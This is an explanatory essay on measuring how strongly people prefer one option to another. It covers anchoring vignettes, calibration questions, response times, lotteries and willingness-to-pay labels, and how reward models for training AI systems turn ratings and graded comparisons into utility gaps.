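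In the anchoring vignettes method, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, respondents rate themselves and also rate fictional people in short descriptions. The method doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between ratings and what they measure. Suppose Ann rates her own health 6 and a fictional patient's health 7, while Bo rates his own health 5 and the same patient's health 3. Ann places herself below the patient and Bo places himself above, so Bo is healthier than Ann although he gave himself a lower number. King and colleagues used the method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the correction.

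The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the fictional person, and that everyone sees the fictional person's situation as equally good or bad. The second assumption is reasonable for a description of someone who can't climb stairs, but it is usually false for stories, because readers like the same story to different degrees. If Ann gives a reference story five stars and Bo gives it two, Ann may rate more generously or she may like the story more.

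The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues developed a related method in 2023. They asked more than 3,000 online workers questions about wellbeing, along with calibration questions designed to have the same correct answer for everyone. A person who gives high ratings on all the calibration questions probably uses the top of the scale freely, so the researchers can adjust that person's other ratings. They found large differences in how people used the scale, and these were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for the differences changed some standard findings about wellbeing.

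Calibration questions could help with ratings of stories because they needn't be about stories. But we would have to assume that someone who is generous when rating, say, how dark a picture is will be equally generous when rating how much they enjoyed a story. Researchers can check whether generosity carries over from one calibration question to another, but not whether it carries over to enjoyment.

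Even a perfect correction of this kind would only give everyone the same reporting function, and we still wouldn't know its shape. If Ann's and Bo's utilities are comparable at all, Ann's four-star story would have a higher utility than Bo's three-star one, but we couldn't say how much higher.

### Can scores help if we know nothing about people's scales?

Wang and Shah prove that ratings can be informative beyond their order, even without assumptions about scale use, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In their example, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned by coin toss. Each reviewer's reporting function is strictly increasing but otherwise unknown, and an adversary may have chosen it. Since each reviewer scores only one paper, the rankings contain no information about which paper is better, and someone who uses only rankings can do no better than guess.

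Wang and Shah's rule usually backs the paper with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger. If the gap is d, it backs the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d))/2,

where w is any strictly increasing function whose values are at least 0 and less than 1. One choice is w(d) = d/(1 + d). For scores of 0.9 and 0.4, d is 0.5 and w(d) is 1/3, so the rule backs the higher score with probability 2/3. Whatever the papers and the reviewers are like, it picks the better paper more than half the time.

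To see why, suppose paper A is better than paper B. A strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.1, and a generous one would give them 0.9 and 0.8. Each reviewer rates one of the papers, and the two possible assignments are equally likely. If the strict reviewer rates A, it scores 0.4 lower than B, and the rule picks A with probability 0.36. If the generous reviewer rates A, it scores 0.8 higher than B, and the rule picks A with probability 0.72. On average, the rule picks the better paper 54% of the time.

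The better paper's lead in one assignment is always larger than its deficit in the other. Let f and g be the reviewers' reporting functions, and let a and b be the true values of A and B. A's leads in the two assignments add up to

[f(a) − g(b)] + [g(a) − f(b)] = [f(a) − f(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because each reviewer would score A above B. So if A trails B in one assignment, it leads by more in the other. The rule gives more weight to larger gaps, so its gain when A leads is greater than its loss when A trails. If A leads in both assignments, the rule favours A in both.

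The rule has to be random, because no fixed rule is right more than half the time for every pair of reviewers. Always picking the paper with the higher score fails if the generous reviewer's lowest score is above the strict reviewer's highest, because the generous reviewer's paper then always wins and is the better one only half the time. Any other fixed rule must sometimes pick the paper with the lower score. Suppose it does so for scores of 0.9 and 0.4 under one of the two assignments of papers to reviewers, and that both reviewers would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.4. Each paper then gets the same score under either assignment, so the rule picks the worse paper under at least one of them and is right at most half the time.

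Comparing two papers' average scores can still fail with many reviewers if each reviewer scores only one paper. One reviewer whose scores are far above everyone else's can determine which paper has the higher average, and that reviewer is assigned to a paper at random. Comparing medians can fail in a similar way. Wang and Shah instead pair each reviewer of one paper with a reviewer of the other, apply their rule to each pair and take a majority vote, which again always beats guessing.

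The gain can be tiny, however. Suppose the strict reviewer would give A 0.11 and B 0.10, and the generous one would give A 0.91 and B 0.90. A, the better paper, trails by 0.79 if the strict reviewer scores it and leads by 0.81 if the generous one does, and the rule is right only 50.2% of the time. This figure approaches 50% as each reviewer's scores for the two papers get closer together.

The protection also reduces accuracy when reviewers are reliable. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, both reviewers reported the papers' true values, so choosing the paper with the higher score would always have been right. Their rule made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the rule made 9% fewer errors than guessing, while always choosing the paper with the higher score did no better than guessing.

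The guarantee depends on random assignment. If the generous reviewer in the 54% example always got B, the rule would pick the better paper only 36% of the time. Readers on a review site choose which stories to rate, and generous readers may favour some authors, so the rule might do worse than guessing there.

The rule recovers only the order of the papers, even though it uses the size of the gap between two scores. As with one reader's stars, the same scores fit papers that differ a little in value or a lot, and the rule treats both cases alike. A wide gap is a reason to be more confident that one paper is better, but it isn't evidence that the paper is much better.

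## What other observations reveal intensity?

To learn how much more a reader likes one story than another, we need to observe something that changes with the size of that difference. Response time is the easiest candidate to collect, since any online survey can record it. A reader is quicker to call a story good when they love it than when they barely like it. People answer faster the further their utility is from a threshold, which psychologists call the chronometric effect.

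Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, trace the finding to a 1931 experiment in which people identified the brighter of two lights faster when the difference in brightness was larger. Later studies found the same pattern in choices between lotteries and between foods. Those studies are weaker evidence because researchers usually have to estimate utility from the choices themselves, whereas they can measure brightness.

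### How do response times separate people who give the same answer?

Suppose a site asks readers whether they like a story and records how long they take. Stories A and B both get 60% likes, but the likes for A come faster:

| Share of all readers who have answered "like" | Within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | Within 4 seconds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
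| Story B | 2% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Let the threshold for a like be 0, and let the timing function c give the response time for each distance from the threshold. We don't know c, only that it falls as the distance grows and is the same for both stories. There is some distance d at which readers take exactly two seconds, so the readers who answer "like" within two seconds are those with a utility of at least d. That is 40% of A's readers but only 10% of B's. In symbols,

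share who answer "like" within t seconds = share with utility of at least c⁻¹(t).

The same reasoning applies to the other times in the table, so A has more enthusiastic readers than B, which we could not have learned from the likes alone.

Response times therefore help most in the top and bottom categories, where people who give the same rating can differ most. In the housing experiment, Bond and Lang could reverse the result because some people in the control group might have been extremely happy. If so, those people should have answered "very happy" especially quickly.

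### Do people with stronger feelings answer faster?

Liu and Netzer recruited 8,007 Americans through Mechanical Turk to test the chronometric effect, and kept 7,468 after checks. Each person answered seven questions on topics such as happiness, trust and willingness to take risks, choosing from two or three possible answers, and then refined each answer. Someone who had said "rather happy", for example, chose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". If the effect exists, people who then chose "very happy" should have answered the first question faster than those who chose "moderately happy".

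Because some people read and click faster than others, Liu and Netzer divided each response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status. Seven questions, two end categories and two versions of the survey gave 28 comparisons. The people with the more extreme follow-up answer were faster on average in all 28, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in 25. Without the correction for personal speed, only 7 of the differences were significant. Liu and Netzer still found 23 significant differences after they dropped participants with suspiciously similar internet addresses, about 40% of the data.

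The link between response time and intensity is clear across thousands of people, but a single response time is only weak evidence of how strongly someone feels. People who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had taken about 36% less time on the first question. When Liu and Netzer compared answers only within each person, the difference shrank to about 10%. Much of the 36% gap may therefore come from people who generally answer quickly and also favour strong answers.

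### Which differences between groups could they detect?

We can conclude that group A's happiness stochastically dominates group B's if, within every time limit, at least as large a share of A as of B has answered "happy" and no larger a share of A than of B has answered "unhappy". To rank only the averages, a weaker condition is enough: within every time limit, A's lead over B in "happy" answers must be at least as large as its lead in "unhappy" ones. Because this condition weighs quick happy answers against equally quick unhappy ones, we must also assume that people equally far above and below the threshold take equally long to answer.

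Liu and Netzer made 63 comparisons between groups, such as married and unmarried people, in the two-answer version. The data were always consistent with a ranking of the averages for satisfaction with work and social life and for willingness to take risks, but often were not for patience. The married participants' lead in work satisfaction held at every response time. Average happiness appeared to rise from low to middle incomes, but the conditions for ranking the averages clearly failed between middle and high incomes.

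These results are less conclusive than the word "detect" suggests. Liu and Netzer count a difference as detected if a statistical test fails to reject the condition, and a test on a small sample would rarely reject it. The rejections are stronger evidence, because they show that some usual assumptions about latent utility are wrong. Liu and Netzer conclude that their evidence is consistent overall with the direction of the results from conventional models.

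In the three-answer version, they couldn't detect any differences. The problem is the middle category, which has a threshold at each end. As happiness rises through it, people answer faster as they move away from the lower threshold, then slower as they approach the upper one. A slow "neither happy nor unhappy" could therefore come from someone near either threshold.

To show dominance without knowing where people fall within the middle category, we must assume the worst case, in which everyone in that category from the happier group is at the bottom of it and everyone from the other group is at the top. The share of the happier group in the bottom two categories must then be no larger than the share of the other group in the bottom category. In the housing experiment, those shares were 73.8% for the movers and 28.8% for the control group, so the condition fails by a wide margin. On a five-star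 scale, the same problem affects two, three and four stars.

Liu and Netzer found no sign of the chronometric effect in their follow-up questions, although in theory a follow-up could help by asking people in the middle which side they lean towards. Among people who refined "rather happy" to "moderately happy", those closer to the first threshold are further from the second, so they should answer the first question slowly and the second quickly. Instead, people who were slow on one question were also slow on the other. Perhaps respondents had already made up their minds. Liu and Netzer therefore suggest offering only two answers and recording response times.

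### What exactly do response times identify?

Benkert and colleagues prove a general theorem for identifying properties of the distribution of utility from answers and response times. We start with any timing function that our assumptions allow, such as one second divided by distance, and use it to convert every answer and time into a utility, which gives a provisional distribution. The true distribution can differ from it only by a transformation that turns our timing function into another allowed one. If a property of the provisional distribution still holds after every such transformation, the true distribution must have it too.

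What we can learn therefore depends on how much we assume about timing:

| Assumption about the timing function | Transformations of utility it allows | What we can detect |
|---|---|---|
| It falls with distance and is the same for both groups | Any increasing one that keeps the threshold at 0 | Whether one group's utility dominates the other's |
| It is also the same above and below the threshold | Only those that treat both sides alike, such as cubing | Some differences in average utility |
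| We know it except for its unit | Multiplication by a positive constant | All differences in average utility, and the ratio of any two utility gaps |

Only the last assumption is enough for preference intensity in the full sense. Suppose three readers like a story and answer after four seconds, two seconds and one second. Here are their utilities under three timing functions:

| Response time in seconds | Utility at 4 seconds | Utility at 2 seconds | Utility at 1 second | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
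|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − utility | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4/utility | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4/√utility | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The times put the readers in order, but the ratio of the gaps depends entirely on the timing function, just as it depended on the reporting function with ratings.

The assumption that timing is the same above and below the threshold rules out exponentiating utility, because that would stretch one side more than the other. But Liu and Netzer found that people nearly always gave the higher answer, such as "happy", faster than the lower one. This may be because more people were far above the threshold, or because positive answers are quicker to give, which would make the assumption false. Benkert and colleagues show how to allow for such a difference by repeating the test with several assumptions about how much faster one answer is.

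They also used Liu and Netzer's survey to revisit Oswald's puzzle about whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. They compared the middle-income group with an even mixture of the low- and high-income groups. If income levels are evenly spaced and the middle group is happier on average than the mixture, the step from low to middle income adds more happiness than the step from middle to high. The data were consistent with this and clearly inconsistent with the opposite. They were also consistent with the middle group's happiness dominating the mixture's, which doesn't require timing to be the same on both sides. This is evidence about the relative size of the two steps, but it covers only three broad income groups and doesn't account for other differences between them.

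Benkert and colleagues tested whether slow answers reveal weak opinions. They used 1,200 people's answers about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. 43% found it morally acceptable to push a man onto the tracks when that was the only way to stop the trolley, and 84% found it acceptable to pull a lever that diverted it so that it killed one person instead. If slow answers reveal weak opinions, people who hesitated before rejecting pushing should be the most likely to accept pulling the lever. Benkert and colleagues used only the answers and response times from the pushing case to predict which of two groups, such as women and men, would differ more in their answers between the two cases. They could make a prediction for eight of nine pairs of groups, and all eight were correct.

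However, their condition also requires the more responsive group to have at least as many people who reject pushing as the other group, so its approval has more room to rise. Some of the predictions might therefore have succeeded without the response times.

### What do response times add to one person's choices?

Suppose a reader chooses between A and B many times. They are in their usual mood 60% of the time, and then they prefer A by 1 unit of utility. The rest of the time, they prefer B by 5 units. They choose A more often, but B's average utility is 1.4 units higher. A Bradley-Terry model would give A the higher score, because it assumes that the noise is symmetric.

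*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how response times can prevent this mistake. The reader in the example chooses B quickly and A slowly, which suggests that the preference for B is stronger when it occurs. The paper proves that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, within every time limit, the reader has chosen A at least as often as B. The proof assumes that strength of preference affects response time in the same way for both options, but assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. In an existing dataset, slightly more than 60% of inconsistent choices met the time-limit condition for one of the options.

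If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank utility differences. Suppose a reader chooses C over A 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, noise has pushed the utility difference below 0. By symmetry, it has pushed the difference above twice its average in another 20% of cases. The reader chooses C fastest in those cases, which make up a quarter of all choices of C. The slowest response time in that quarter is therefore the response time for a difference of twice the average.

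If the reader chooses C over B 60% of the time, the same argument applies to the fastest two-thirds of those choices, because 40% is two-thirds of 60%. Suppose the fastest quarter of the choices of C over A ends at 1.5 seconds, and the fastest two-thirds of the choices of C over B ends at 3 seconds. The gap between C and A is then larger than the gap between C and B, so the reader prefers B to A, even though they never compared the two. Comparing average or median times instead could give the wrong answer.

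Bradley-Terry scores can rank gaps in utility only if the noise is equally large for every pair, whereas this method needs the noise to be symmetric. A ranking of enough gaps would determine utility up to a positive affine transformation, as Suppes and Winet showed for people's direct judgements. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that response times predicted new choices between lotteries better than standard utility estimates did in two datasets.

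The method needs many choices between the same options, and people who remember their earlier choice may repeat it quickly regardless of the size of the utility gap. It also fails if some differences are easier to see than others. If people rejected a spelling error at once but took longer to notice dangerous medical advice, the spelling error would seem to matter more.

### Can reward models learn from response times?

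Developers usually have only one comparison per pair of responses, so they can't use percentiles of response times. *ResponseRank* ranks different comparisons by response time. Suppose an annotator chooses B over A in one second and C over B in four. The method trains the reward model to make the gap between A and B larger than the gap between B and C. It compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and uses only their order. One very long time, perhaps because the annotator took a break, therefore has a limited effect.

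Within each group, the probability that a comparison ranks as the strongest is

e^(its score gap) / Σ e^(score gap),

where the sum covers every comparison in the group and a dummy comparison with a gap of 0. The method repeats the formula for the remaining comparisons until it has ranked them all. The dummy always comes last, which penalises the reward model for scoring a loser above a winner. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

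In simulations, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the sizes of the utility gaps better than that model, and it did worse when the researchers shuffled the response times. But the researchers had generated those times from the utility gaps, so the simulations show that the method can use the chronometric effect but don't show that real annotators' response times contain it.

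The researchers then tried three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers, with four judgements of each pair. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a model identifies better answers:

| Signal of preference strength | Result compared with the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
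| Annotators' own description of a preference as "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, which could be due to chance |
| Response time | No useful improvement |

The annotators also had to explain their choices and judge the answers in several categories, and this extra work may have hidden any effect of preference strength on time. The time spent reading long answers could also hide this effect.

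Agreement worked best, but like a win rate, it can reach 100% even if every annotator's preference is slight. The benchmark also tests only whether the reward model orders answers correctly, so better results don't show that the model has learned the right gaps between them. With real annotators, nobody knows what the right gaps are.

### Can we ask people directly?

Direct questions about intensity avoid some of these problems, but each has its own unknown link between utility and the answer:

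| Method | Example question | Unknown link |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Would you rather have B for certain, or a 90% chance of C and otherwise A? | How the person weighs chances and feels about risk |
| Gap comparison | Is the improvement from A to B bigger than the improvement from B to C? | What the person counts as a bigger improvement |
| Graded comparison | Is B slightly better than A, or much better? | How large a gap the person calls "much better" |

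Lotteries have the advantage that the choice can have real consequences. They also let us find the user's point of indifference quickly. If a user prefers B for certain to a 50%, a 75% and an 87.5% chance of C, but prefers a 93.75% chance of C to B, we need only four questions to place that point between 87.5% and 93.75%. Suppose it is at 90%. Under expected utility, B is then nine-tenths of the way from A to C, so the gap between A and B is nine times the gap between B and C. But if the user gives a 90% chance a weight of only 0.7, B is seven-tenths of the way, and the first gap is only 2.3 times the second.

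Stories are awkward prizes because a user has to read them before judging them, and can't then win the pleasure of reading them for the first time. We could offer the next chapter of each story instead, but the user may value it differently from the story they rated. For an AI assistant, the lottery could decide which of three drafts the user gets to send.

Gap comparisons don't involve risk, but people may answer a different question from the one we asked. Suppose A is a crime story, B is a romance and C is the same romance with a better ending. A user may say that the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C only because A and B are less alike. We can test whether the answers at least behave like comparisons of lengths, as Suppes and Winet's axioms require. If they often don't, no set of utilities fits them.

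Graded comparisons are quicker, but they are ratings of the gaps between options. If a user calls B "much better" than A and C "slightly better" than B, the first gap is larger, as long as the user applies these labels the same way both times. Two gaps that the user labels "much better" may still differ greatly in size.

Graded comparisons can reveal more if we have many stories. Suppose we find a chain in which each story is only just "much better" than the one before. If the threshold for "much better" is always the same utility gap, the steps are equal, and we can compare differences in utility by counting steps. But a user may require a larger improvement before calling one excellent story much better than another. The steps would then be larger near the top of the chain, and we couldn't tell this from the chain alone.

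### When can these methods check one another?

A second method can help us estimate the unknown link in the first. Suppose a user is indifferent between B and a 90% chance of C, but their gap comparisons put B seven-tenths of the way from A to C. We can reconcile the two by assuming the user gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.7. One story can't test this assumption, because some weight will always make the methods agree. If we have twenty stories, we can estimate the weights from ten of them and predict the answers about the other ten. Accurate predictions would make it much more plausible that both methods measure the same utility. In a similar test, one correction for probability weighting made all four of Abdellaoui and colleagues' measurements of the utility of money agree.

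We can check response times in the same way. We could use lotteries and gap comparisons to estimate the utilities of some stories, plot response times against the utility gaps, and see whether the curve predicts the times for other stories. If short and long stories need different curves, reading time is affecting the response times. If one curve fits them all, we could use response times for thousands of further comparisons, where asking about lotteries would take too long.

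Agreement between methods is most convincing when they would go wrong for different reasons. Win rates and response times both depend on how easy it is to see a difference, so both could wrongly suggest that a spelling correction matters as much as a medical one. In a lottery, the user has to consider what would happen if they got each answer. If the medical correction gets far more weight in the lotteries than in the response times, the times probably reflect how easily people notice the errors.

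## When does training AI on ratings require intensity?

Measuring intensity takes time, and AI developers don't always need it. The order of a person's preferences is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, as Sun and colleagues argued.

But developers can rarely improve every answer at once, so they have to decide whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another. Suppose they must release either system X or system Y, and a user has compared the two systems' answers to three equally common prompts. Here are two sets of utility gaps that could lie behind the user's choices:

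| Prompt | Better answer | Gap in the first case | Gap in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take these two medicines together? | X | 10 | 1 |
| Write a thank-you note | Y | 2 | 2 |
| Summarise this film | Y | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, X's average utility is 2 higher than Y's, because (10 − 2 − 2)/3 = 2. In the second case, Y's is 1 higher. The comparisons are the same in both cases, with Y preferred on two of the three prompts.

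The developers would need only the order if they could combine X's medical answer with Y's other two. Training doesn't usually allow this, because it changes the whole system. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum followed 100 examples through a training run. The fit improved on average but got worse for 27% of the examples.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove which changes to the rewards preserve the ranking of systems by average reward. We can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, because every system answers the same prompts. But if we multiply the rewards, we must use the same positive number for every prompt. Multiplying the rewards for medical prompts alone could change which system comes first.

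The gaps can matter even for a single prompt if training adjusts the probabilities of answers rather than selecting the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically maximise average reward minus a penalty for moving far from the original system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger k is. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and k is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the better answer's probability rises to 73%, and if they differ by 3, it rises to 95%.

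### Can an algorithm choose the best system from comparisons alone?

Whitfill and Slocum study algorithms that are given only a developer's choices between pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. They prove that no such algorithm selects the developer's favourite available system for every possible set of preferences. A system may answer the same prompt differently each time, so they treat it as a list of lotteries, one for each prompt. They assume that the developer's preferences between systems meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the developer ranks systems by average reward.

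The proof uses only two systems and two prompts, with each system better on a different prompt. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that each prefers a different system. However many answers they compare, their comparisons will be identical, so the algorithm must choose the same system for both, and one of them gets the system they like less.

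The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that usually chooses well. It also depends on what the developer compares, because a single ordinal judgement between the two whole systems would settle the choice between them. But Whitfill and Slocum think that a person might need weeks to compare two real chatbots this way. The theorem also assumes that comparisons contain no noise. If the noise had a known form, win rates would reveal the gaps in intensity, although there are doubts about whether frequency measures importance.

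### Does willingness to pay supply the missing gaps?

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for the gaps in money. They hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of AI answers. For each pair, a labeler chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The researchers then looked for rewards that minimised the total of

(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − payment)².

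They prove that, with enough data, maximising the average of these rewards selects the preferred system, provided that payments equal utility gaps.

The labelers reported that stating a payment added only about 6% to 10% to the time each comparison took. The payments look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. In one, a labeler gave a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In the other, a labeler gave only 0.13 to getting the better of two accurate accounts of the nuclear family.

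To test whether the payments contained more than noise, the researchers trained one model on the payments and another only on which answer won, then used both to predict the payments for new pairs. The payment-trained model's squared error was 56% lower. This is good evidence that payments contain consistent information the other model did not learn from the winners. It doesn't show that payments are proportional to the utility gap, because the payment-trained model would still have predicted better if every labeler had stated the square of that gap.

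Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of payments contradicts the Bradley-Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, while the distribution across thousands of different pairs depends mostly on which pairs the researchers chose.

Reading the payments as utility gaps requires several further assumptions:

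- **Stated payments match real ones.** Nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If labelers exaggerated every payment by the same factor, the ranking of systems would not change, but it could change if they exaggerated large payments more.
- **Utility is linear in money.** This is safest for small sums, and it has a testable consequence: a labeler who would pay $3 to replace A with B and $2 to replace B with C should pay $5 to replace A with C.
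- **Labelers care equally on average.** The researchers divided each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real differences in how much the labelers cared. Only one labeler judged each training pair, and in a small separate sample the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.
- **Labelers share the developer's priorities.** The theorem concerns the developer's preferences between systems, but the payments come from labelers, who may have no need of medical advice themselves.

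The dataset also mixes two units, because for some pairs the labelers valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

### Do the payments improve training?

The most direct test used pairs of imaginary systems that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each system as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version of DPO that fits the payments instead. In 401 trials, the payment version favoured the labeler's preferred system 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the payment version was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

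Ignoring intensity usually did no harm, but it mattered when the methods disagreed. Two details make the result less certain. Labelers judged the whole systems after stating their payments, so they may have added up those amounts. The researchers also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of the user, so the gaps were exact. Training on these gaps raised the average reward 50% more than training on winners alone. This shows how useful true gaps would be, but not whether people can report them.

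The third experiment trained a small language model on the real payments:

| Measure | Trained on winners | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the better answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by an AI system's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
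| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if the payments directed training towards important differences. But most of the gains are small, the paper gives no margins of error for them, and the first row is barely above chance. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises change. Across three settings of that penalty, the payment version's score in the second row ranged from 28% to 76%, though it always beat ordinary DPO. The Arena-Hard result is weak evidence about priorities, because a win rate counts trivial and important wins equally.

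### How do reward models turn labels into gaps?

Most developers collect ratings or graded comparisons rather than payments. The training formula then has to turn labels such as "four stars" or "slightly better" into differences in reward, and each common formula does so by assumption:

| Method | What training does with a label | What fixes the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Predicts the number of stars | Equal steps in stars are equal steps in utility |
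| Conversion to pairs | Keeps only which answer has more stars | The log-odds of winning equal the utility gap |
| Margins | Demands a larger lead for a stronger preference | The developer chose the right leads |
| Scaling | Gives a stronger preference more weight | The developer chose the right weights |
| Soft labels | Treats a label as a probability of winning | Each label stands for a share of people |
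| Learned thresholds | Estimates how large a gap earns each label | Logistic noise adds to the gap, and everyone shares the thresholds |

If ratings are only ordinal, relabelling five stars as ten should change nothing. With regression, it changes the scores, because the model is now trained to score the best answers six points above the four-star ones, rather than one. Converting the ratings to pairs avoids this problem, since the higher-rated answer in each pair stays the same. But if we then fit a Bradley-Terry model, we can't replace utility with any increasing transformation of it, because the difference in utility between two answers must equal the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

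Margins make the result depend on numbers that the developer picks. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference, according to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

−log σ(score gap − margin),

where σ is the logistic function and the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and everyone gives the same strength. The best-fitting gap is 1.0 without a margin, 1.6 with a margin of 1 and 3.5 with a margin of 3. The learned gap therefore reflects the developer's choice of margin as well as the comparisons.

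Scaling multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". If we fit a single pair, the gap becomes

log[(share for A × average weight for A)/(share for B × average weight for B)].

When both sides feel equally strongly, the weights cancel, and the gap is 1.0 whether the preferences are all slight or all strong. When 73% slightly prefer A and 27% strongly prefer B, the weighted totals are 0.73 for A and 0.81 for B, so B gets the higher score. Scaling is therefore a weighted vote, based on the assumption that one strong preference should count as much as three slight ones. A real reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once, so the weights also determine which pairs it fits best.

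In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This makes soft labels easier to interpret, but the labels then measure how many people prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. Under this guideline, an annotator should give the strongest label to a spelling correction that everyone prefers, even if it matters little to them. Liu and colleagues want to avoid wasting graded labels, as they say happened with Llama 3. Its developers collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the comparisons labelled with the other two.

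Afsharrad and colleagues avoid hand-picked numbers by applying ordered logit to the score gaps, so training estimates the thresholds between labels along with the scores. This is an improvement because the data now determine how much wider the gap for "much better" is than the gap for "slightly better". But as with star ratings, we could stretch large gaps and their thresholds together without changing any prediction. If annotators had compared three or more answers to each prompt, the gaps would have to add up, which would limit the stretching, but the researchers' data have only one pair per comparison task.

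The scale of the scores can also grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training example in the right category, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite scores fit best. The same is true of an unbeaten story in the Bradley-Terry model. They therefore add a penalty for large thresholds, which in effect sets the unit of the scores.

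### Does better benchmark accuracy show that a model has learned the gaps?

Researchers mostly test these methods on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer to one prompt. Like RewardBench 2, it tests only whether a reward model puts the answers in the right order. In the three-prompt example, a reward model with the first set of gaps and one with the second would both score 100% but recommend different systems.

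Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran the cleanest comparison of ratings and graded comparisons, because annotators gave both for the same prompts and answers. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or showed no clear overall preference, the researchers had 7,118 comparisons. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network:

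| Method | RewardBench score | Score when training starts from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A further adjustment raised the best score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters little as long as training uses the strength of preferences. The 0.3-point gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry is small enough to be chance. Combining the two methods gave better results, which suggests that ratings and comparisons contain different information. Annotators also showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

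The reliability of the strength labels is less clear. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.49 in the raw data. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and uncertain pairs, but removing these would raise agreement in almost any data.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. Their main version of learned thresholds had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons with other methods. They also tested whether a reward model could predict the preference strength that annotators had chosen, which is more relevant to intensity than ranking is. On 448 new pairs, their model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When they instead added thresholds to finished reward models, the best figures were 16.1%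 and 48.7%. Training the thresholds and the reward model together therefore helps the model learn how annotators use the labels, but the same predictions fit many different sets of utility gaps.

In another of their tests, they shifted anywhere from a quarter to all of the training labels by one level. The average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. That stability is welcome if we want only the order of preferences, but it means that even large errors in reported strength may not show up in the score.

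They also report that their model's mistakes are much milder. When it prefers the wrong answer, that answer is ahead by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two models' scores need not have the same unit. The penalty on thresholds limits the scale of their model's scores but not the Bradley-Terry model's.

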